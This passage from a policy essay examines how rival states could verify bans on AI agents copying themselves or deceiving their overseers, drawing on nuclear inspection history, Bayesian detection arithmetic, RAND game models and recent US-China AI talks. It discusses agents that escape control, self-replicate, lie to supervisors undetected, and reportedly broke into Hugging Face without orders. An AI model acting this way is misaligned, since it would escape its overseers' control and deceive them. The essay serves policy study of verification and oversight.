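Rules on military and intelligence uses are much harder to verify, because few methods can check compliance without revealing other secrets. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules for AI-enabled weapons as "Very limited" today and only "Limited" after five years, since a weapon moves around and its owner won't want inspectors to examine it. A classified data center falls somewhere between the two cases, because it stays in one place and runs ordinary chips, but its work is as sensitive as a weapon's.

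### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect an underground explosion from far away but couldn't always distinguish it from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet government feared that the inspectors would spy, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven.

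Mark Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an article on verifying limits on AI, that no seismologist had calculated either number, three inspections a year or seven. Each was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could tolerate. If fifty tremors a year had been suspicious, three inspections would have covered 6% of them and seven would have covered 14%. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the talks for a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

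Governments often accept less verification than the problem requires. According to AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have a general explanation for such failures, which Daley applies to AI. To be sure that a rival is complying, a state needs to see inside the rival's facilities, but what it sees may help it win a later war. The Washington think tank CNAS (2022) likewise notes that reassuring a competitor through openness can expose a state's own military weaknesses. The problem is worst where satellites can't show whether a state is complying and where forbidden and permitted work take place in the same building.

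The same chips in an AI data center may serve customers, researchers and intelligence analysts. An inspector checking how much computing a training run used could also learn how fast a country can mobilize its chips, which sites do national security work, and how a leading company organizes its research.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Many advocates hope that technology will ease this conflict by letting states check more while seeing less. Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that it can also make the conflict worse. His test case is an imagined agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance.

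If the agreement required only a monthly total of computing from each site, AI tools could combine those totals with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records to estimate when a company will finish its next model. Knowing this, the company's government would provide less data. The other government would then be less sure of compliance and ask for more access, which would make the first government more afraid of spying. Politicians who oppose the agreement could point to the remaining doubt and demand a stricter standard.

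States would also have to consider what a rival might learn by using future tools on old data. Better analysis tools could therefore mean fewer agreements that both sides would accept, even though they would make cheating easier to catch.

The political part of this argument has a precedent in the debates over a full test ban, when experts pointed out that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was physically possible, but its practicality depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and engineering. Opponents and supporters of the ban each chose the assumptions that suited their case. Daley expects the same in debates over any AI agreement, with opponents presenting each imaginable evasion as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable.

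Daley's example is an easier case than a ban on behavior. Inspectors can check the size of a training run from totals, but they would need to see the content of an agent's work to check whether it lied to its supervisor. The conflict between reassurance and secrecy would therefore probably be worse under a deception ban than under the agreement he had in mind. A replication ban based on keys would be closer to his case, since inspectors could count sessions and keys without reading anything.

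### Showing only what the rule requires

Negotiators have long used *managed access*, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a short-notice inspection may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off its computers. It may also ask the inspectors to test samples only for the presence or absence of banned chemicals. This lets inspectors learn whether a nerve agent is present without learning the formula of a commercial product.

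Logging off the computers would defeat the purpose of an AI inspection, but the jointly secured cluster would work much like a test that reports only presence or absence. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA used the same idea to develop equipment that could confirm a sealed container held weapons-grade plutonium. The equipment measured the contents behind an electronic barrier and showed inspectors only a green or red light, because the full measurement would have revealed the weapon's design. The governments never put the system into use.

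Pass-or-fail results reveal much less than logs. A thousand of them contain at most 125 bytes, far too little to steal a model, but a rival could use each test to ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether an agent had ever connected to a particular ministry's server. To rule out such questions, the operator would have to approve every test beforehand, which would let it prepare its model to pass.

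Daley calls the quality that inspectors need *filterability*, meaning that the inspected state should be able to confirm for itself what the instruments collected, what the inspectors kept and what they passed on. He mentions recent research that measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he considers it unproven that a full system could resist a hostile government. Cryptography can limit what one message reveals, but governments would still have to decide how much doubt to tolerate.

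Daley recommends that scientists from the rival countries test equipment together before their governments take positions. A group of experts did this for nuclear tests, and its methods became part of the 1996 treaty that bans all such tests. The group needed about two decades. Because Daley thinks AI moves too fast for that, he proposes short rounds of testing, perhaps starting unofficially.

### Could it work on a classified network?

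The isolation of classified networks would help inspectors, who could trace the cables to confirm that a network has no outside link. An AI agent there would also have difficulty sending out a copy of itself. States might also agree to disclose secret sites. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. For armed forces that want to hide their computers from attack, Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centers built into shipping containers. Inspectors would examine a container, fit it with monitoring equipment and let the army move it to an undisclosed location.

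The agency could report its counts of sessions and keys a year late, after the operations concerned had ended. The commitments would prevent it from rewriting the records in the meantime. The delay would keep a rival from learning during a crisis that the agency's AI use had doubled the week before. For a ban on unapproved copying, this might make an inspection tolerable, although the agency would still have to let foreign devices into a secret building. The US Department of War, which took offense when Anthropic asked about a single operation, would probably resist that.

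Deception would be harder to check on such a network, because inspectors would need the content of the sessions. An agent sorting intercepted messages has those messages in its input, and to re-run the session the agency would have to load them onto a cluster of computers supplied by its rival. A leak of a company's records would expose trade secrets, but a leak of an agency's records could show the rival which of its own officials were under surveillance or who had betrayed it.

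A clean test result would let the agency keep its logs closed. If the result is unclear or worrying, Baker and colleagues expect the other side to ask for an explanation, then a focused investigation, and then more intrusive monitoring. The agency would have to show its rival the logs of a secret operation or refuse, and a refusal might count as a violation of the treaty.

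## What a rival can conclude when no evidence arrives

If an agency keeps its logs closed, a rival has only the evidence it can find for itself, and in most years it may find none. Some officials will take the lack of evidence as a sign that the ban is holding, while others will say that a careful violator leaves no trace. Which group is closer to the truth depends mainly on how often the rival would detect a breach.

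### How much silence proves

The calculation needs three numbers:

- *p* is the rival's belief, before the year begins, that the other state will break the ban during it.
- *d* is the chance that a breach produces a signal that reaches the rival, for instance from a victim, an informant or an instrument.
- *f* is the false-alarm rate, the chance that such a signal appears in a year with no breach, perhaps because an informant lied or an analyst misread ordinary network traffic.

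Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when evidence arrives. In words, the rival adds up all the ways in which it could have come to see what it saw, and asks what share of them involve a breach. In symbols:

Belief in a breach after silence = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Belief in a breach after a signal = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival starts with a 20% belief that a state is breaching the ban. Over a year, a breach produces a visible signal 10% of the time, and a compliant state sets off a false alarm 1% of the time. Of 1,000 such states, about 200 are in breach, and 20 of those produce a signal. Of the 800 that comply, 8 set off a false alarm. The other 972 states produce no signal, and 180 of them are in breach, so a rival that sees nothing all year lowers its belief only from 20% to 18.5%. A rival that sees a signal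 raises its belief to about 71%, because 20 of the 28 states that produce one are in breach.

If 70% of breaches produced evidence, only 60 of the 200 violators would stay hidden, and finding no evidence would lower the estimated chance of a violation to about 7%. The table also includes a higher false-alarm rate.

| Chance that a breach shows | False-alarm rate | Belief after a silent year | Belief after one signal |
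|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 18.5% | 71% |
| 10% | 5% | 19.1% | 33% |
| 70% | 1% | 7.0% | 95% |
| 70% | 5% | 7.3% | 78% |

More false alarms barely change what a rival can conclude from silence, but when breaches rarely produce evidence, they make any signal much less informative. This is a problem for behavior bans because much of what leaks out has an innocent explanation. A report that an agent started forty sessions could reflect a breach or an ordinary afternoon's work. If compliant states produced such reports as often as violators did, the rival could learn nothing from them.

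Years without evidence can lower a rival's suspicion, but only of breaches that continue. If a forbidden program would run without a break and have an independent 10% chance of being detected each year, ten years without evidence would lower a rival's belief that it exists from 20% to about 8%. Waiting doesn't help with an agent that copied itself once and then shut the copy down, because it produces no new evidence the following year.

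Nobody has measured d, the chance of detecting a violation, for any ban on AI behavior. It might be around 70% for a limit on large training sites, but for a lie that an agent tells its supervisor on a sealed network, even 10% is probably too high.

### What the sum leaves out

A single figure for d averages over an important difference. A breach is much more likely to produce a signal if the violating state knows about it, because informants can report only what somebody knows. Suppose operators notice half of all breaches, and those show 70% of the time, while the unnoticed half show 1% of the time. Overall, breaches then show 35.5% of the time, and silence lowers the rival's belief that a breach has occurred from 20% to 14%.

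After a silent year, the chance the rival gives to a breach that the other government is hiding falls from 10% to about 3%, while the chance it gives to a breach that the other government hasn't noticed rises from 10% to almost 11%. So the rival has learned a fair amount about the other government's honesty but nothing reassuring about how that government's AI systems behave.

The formula also doesn't determine when a government should act. Suppose a government thinks that ignoring a real breach would be 20 times as bad as wrongly accusing a compliant state. It should then act whenever it puts the probability of a breach above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Good monitoring that finds nothing still leaves that probability at 7%, so this government would never feel reassured. Panda and McKeon observe that the graver a technology's consequences, the more governments have to plan for worst cases, and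 that fear of a Soviet first strike never really left American thinking. A government that fears superintelligence in enemy hands will probably reason the same way.

Finally, the calculation treats p as fixed, although a government chooses whether to cheat. A government that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat, so a higher d should also lower p. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, deals with this connection.

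### When rivals choose how visible to be

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, models two states racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. First, each state chooses how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry, beyond what its domestic policy requires. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, each state complies with an agreement to hold back, races openly or cheats in secret. Neither can directly observe whether the other is complying.

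The oversight stage comes first because it determines what evidence will exist later. Suppose Beijing asks Washington whether any American laboratory is running an undeclared project. Without a registry of chips or any audits, American officials can only reply that they know of none. They would give the same reply whether or not a laboratory was cheating, so even a sincere reply carries no information. Sytsma and Moon conclude that without domestic oversight rivals cannot credibly commit to restraint, even when both want it. They add that restraint both rivals prefer may still fail if one doubts that the other will make its conduct verifiable.

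A state that expects to share in any catastrophe it causes already has a reason not to cause one, but only the prospect of being caught will stop a state that cheats to reach AGI first. That prospect deters less as AGI approaches, because less time remains for punishment. As a simple illustration, which is not RAND's own, suppose cheating is worth 10 units, the chance of getting caught is 50%, and punishment takes away 4 units a year until AGI arrives. With ten years to go, the expected punishment is 20 units, which is more than the gain from cheating, but with three years to go it is 6 units, which is less than the gain.

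Sytsma and Moon think that as AGI approaches, only instruments tied to what happens after it arrives may still deter states from breaking the rules. One example would presumably be an agreement to share the gains from AGI only with states that had complied. Sytsma and Moon advise governments to build such instruments early, while ordinary punishment still works.

All three moves in the second stage are government decisions. That fits a pause on development, but an agent can break a behavior ban without anyone deciding that it should. The threat of sanctions doesn't deter an agent from starting a copy of itself, and can only push the agent's operator to supervise it more closely. So the model's finding about oversight applies very well to behavior bans, while its findings about deterrence apply much less.

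Time also limits agreements to pause frontier development. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind, and asks how long each side would have to respond if the other secretly resumed work. Chips keep accumulating during a pause, so the longer it has lasted, the faster a country that cheats can make the same progress. In his example, the follower would need 12 months to catch a halted leader at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months two years in.

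As this window shrinks, deterring a breakout takes more monitoring, and the pause stops being worthwhile once monitoring costs more than either country gains from the pause. In the example this happens at month 18.9, when the window has fallen to 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would postpone it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start. If both countries also committed to verified safety research, cooperation could last until month 25.5. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

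Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and the results depend on payoffs he assumed for each country. His monitoring costs include resources but not the secrets that monitoring exposes, which many governments would consider the greater loss. Despite these simplifications, a signal still counts only if it arrives in time to act on, and a rival should judge d by that standard. Confirming the Soviet biological weapons program took more than two years after the first defector spoke, about four times as long as Gan's critical window.

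### Limiting chips or training instead

One response is to regulate something easier to see instead of behavior, such as the size of training runs. Daley stresses that a large run can leave evidence before the model is complete, when a rival still has time to object. Breaches of such a limit would be visible often enough, and last long enough, that a lack of evidence would suggest compliance. *The Closing Window* (2026) points to a precedent for the access required: the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. States may still refuse such monitoring at data centers they consider sensitive.

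The main objection is that the rule would no longer forbid the conduct that worried people. Existing models could copy themselves or mislead their overseers without another training run, so a limit on training would not stop them. The limit might not hold back capability for long either. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer, and that more efficient methods may let a permitted run produce what the limit was meant to prevent. The agreement that Scher examines would address this by also restricting research, but small research experiments are about as hard to see from outside as an agent's conduct.

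A rule that is easy to check may be hard to agree on. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei considered a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. Limits on training are worth wanting because they would slow the arrival of systems better able to break the red lines, but they can't replace rules for the systems already running.

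### Oversight at home that a rival can believe

Another response is to keep the behavior bans and give each state the means to see what its own systems do. RAND recommends that governments treat registries of computing power, licensing, audits and incident reporting as part of their security, arguing that these produce the evidence any later agreement will need. Such oversight is the best remedy for breaches that a government hasn't noticed. In the invented example, if operators noticed every breach and each breach showed 70% of the time, silence would lower the rival's belief in a breach to 7% instead of 14%. Governments would also have their own reasons to pay for oversight, since unnoticed deception by its own systems hurts a government first.

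A rival still has to believe overseers the other side has chosen. RAND suggests making this easier with shared monitoring platforms, technical help for the rival's own overseers, and chips that can prove what they ran without revealing secrets. It adds that whether restraint is feasible depends on the rival that finds transparency more burdensome. Transparency could be very burdensome for both rivals when it involves their intelligence agencies.

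Better oversight can also make an honest state look less compliant, because a state that searches thoroughly will have more breaches to report than one that doesn't search. A rival should therefore consider how many breaches each country's system would have caught, and treat the absence of reported breaches in a country without audits as almost no evidence of compliance.

American politics makes missing evidence harder to interpret. According to VOA, President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. The audits that leading companies accepted in September are voluntary, so a foreign government can't count on them continuing after a dispute between a company and its auditor.

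### Norms that nobody checks

Governments could also reasonably adopt the bans without trying to verify them. A general doesn't want software that lies to him, and a government that forbids its systems to deceive their overseers is mostly protecting itself. RAND's finding that shared danger partly deters cheating applies here. A public norm would also give engineers and officers something to cite when a superior asks them to switch off a safeguard. According to a War on the Rocks analysis (2026) of measures that rivals use to reassure each other, observed departures from shared expectations can give early warning even without verification.

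The obvious counterexample is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly broke for years. But Soviet leaders wanted the weapons it banned, whereas hardly any government wants its own AI to deceive it. Governments are instead tempted to supervise their AI less, because supervision takes time and a rival may be moving faster.

This temptation is probably stronger for the ban on self-replication than for the ban on deceiving overseers. A military hacking unit might well want agents that copy themselves without asking, since waiting for approval slows an operation. It has no comparable use for agents that mislead its own officers. An unverified norm against deceiving overseers therefore looks more plausible than one against replication, and deception is also the conduct that outsiders are least likely to detect. A rival would have good reason to suspect that armed forces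 ignore the replication norm whenever it gets in the way.

### Warning and notice

States can ask for less than a ban. Under what Daley calls reciprocal warning, each side keeps developing AI but lets the other see enough to avoid a bad surprise. He considers this weaker than a cap on capability but still useful, because it makes surprise less harmful without asking either side to stop. He thinks it most plausible when neither government can be sure that a temporary lead would last. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the country ahead would have little reason to provide the warning its rival would want.

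Applied to behavior, this means that a government would tell its rival when one of its AI agents had escaped or broken into something, and neither government would have to prove that nothing else had happened. But the operator holds the evidence, and it can't report a breach it hasn't noticed and may not want to report one it has. Daley adds that if a monitoring system detects a forbidden training run only after somebody has copied the finished model, the information comes too late to be a warning. The same is true of a notice about an agent that has already spread.

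States can also stop sending notices. War on the Rocks gives the example of Russia, which announced in 2023 that it would no longer share information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness.

### The US-China channel after Shenzhen

The United States and China have chosen something close to this last option. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. An investor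 quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

War on the Rocks points out that the arrangements include no means of verification or enforcement and don't amount to arms control. It classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. The best-known precedent is the Cold War hotline, set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. Washington used it to communicate with Moscow during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up permanent centers for reducing nuclear risk, and in 2013 they extended the centers' role to cyber crises. President Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

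Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. China's account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, which appeared before the American government had published its own account. None of the accounts of the meeting describes terms for verification.

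The next day, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said they agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first rule would apply when software chooses a radar to jam, but the second might not.

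VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks mentions the understanding. The Chinese side may not describe it as Bessent does. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua said Xi had told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". China's account of the September meeting used nearly the same phrase, so Xi may have been repeating a general position.

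Even if put in writing, the understanding would be a rule about how commanders use AI. It would not forbid copying or deception, though a commander whose AI system gives him false information has little control over his decision. It would also be difficult to verify, because an outsider who sees a missile launch can't see whether an officer weighed the decision or just followed an AI system's recommendation. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University had urged the two governments in September to define "meaningful human control" jointly, so that they would not use the same words for different degrees of autonomy, according to The Straits Times. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under wartime pressure.

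More may follow, since Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports Trump saying that both leaders want regulations, and they expect to meet again in Miami in December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, still thought any arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. For now, the channel could make the rival more likely to learn of a breach only when the operator knows about it and the operator's government decides to report it.

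### A runaway agent or an ordered attack

Explaining an intrusion would be the hardest use of the channel. Suppose Chinese engineers find an AI agent inside a power grid's control system and trace it to an American network. In an article quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that no deliberate attack was under way. Jiang proposes a military hotline, over which a government could say that an operation was accidental or unauthorized, or that it was still investigating.

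A government's message that an intrusion was an accident would be weak evidence by itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the victim initially thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. A government whose agent escaped its control would call the intrusion an accident 95% of the time, and a government that had ordered the attack would say the same 80% of the time, because that is the obvious lie. By Bayes' rule, the message lowers the victim's belief in a deliberate attack only from 50% to about 46%.

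The message would be far more persuasive if it came with things an attacker would rarely provide, such as the agent's instructions, its transcripts, the addresses of other machines it had reached, and permission for outsiders to examine the records. Suppose a government would provide all this in 60% of accidents but only 5% of ordered attacks. Receiving it would then lower the probability the victim assigns to a deliberate attack to about 8%. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in relied on this kind of evidence when they concluded that OpenAI's agents had not followed orders.

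But such evidence takes time to gather, and an operator may not suspect its own agents at first, as OpenAI didn't. A government that responded on the first day might honestly deny any involvement and then have to withdraw the denial, which would make it look like a lie to the victim. It would do better to promise an investigation and shut down any agents that could be responsible. The victim could then at least see whether the intrusion stopped, although a deliberate attacker could also stop on request.

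American and Chinese experts warn that governments might have only minutes to decide whether an AI system's interference with a nuclear command network was an attack, The Straits Times reports. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, Chinese officials refused American calls over the existing military line. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says no one in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days.

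A series of games described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* suggests the same, though the games dealt with influence campaigns and not runaway agents. Players acting as American policymakers faced a Chinese campaign that mixed propaganda with physical attacks, and they struggled to identify who was responsible soon enough for the answer to be useful.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposes that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems, and Jiang proposes a similar ban. Under such a red line, a government that said its agent had acted alone would be admitting a breach. The excuse would be slightly more believable because making it would expose the government to a penalty, but a government afraid of the penalty might say nothing. The two countries could avoid this by treating prompt notice, with records attached,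 much more leniently than concealment.

The parties to a ban would have to agree in advance which records to provide as evidence. For a commercial agent, these could be transcripts with trade secrets removed. An intelligence service might prefer to let the other side suspect an attack rather than release transcripts that could reveal what else its agent had been searching for.
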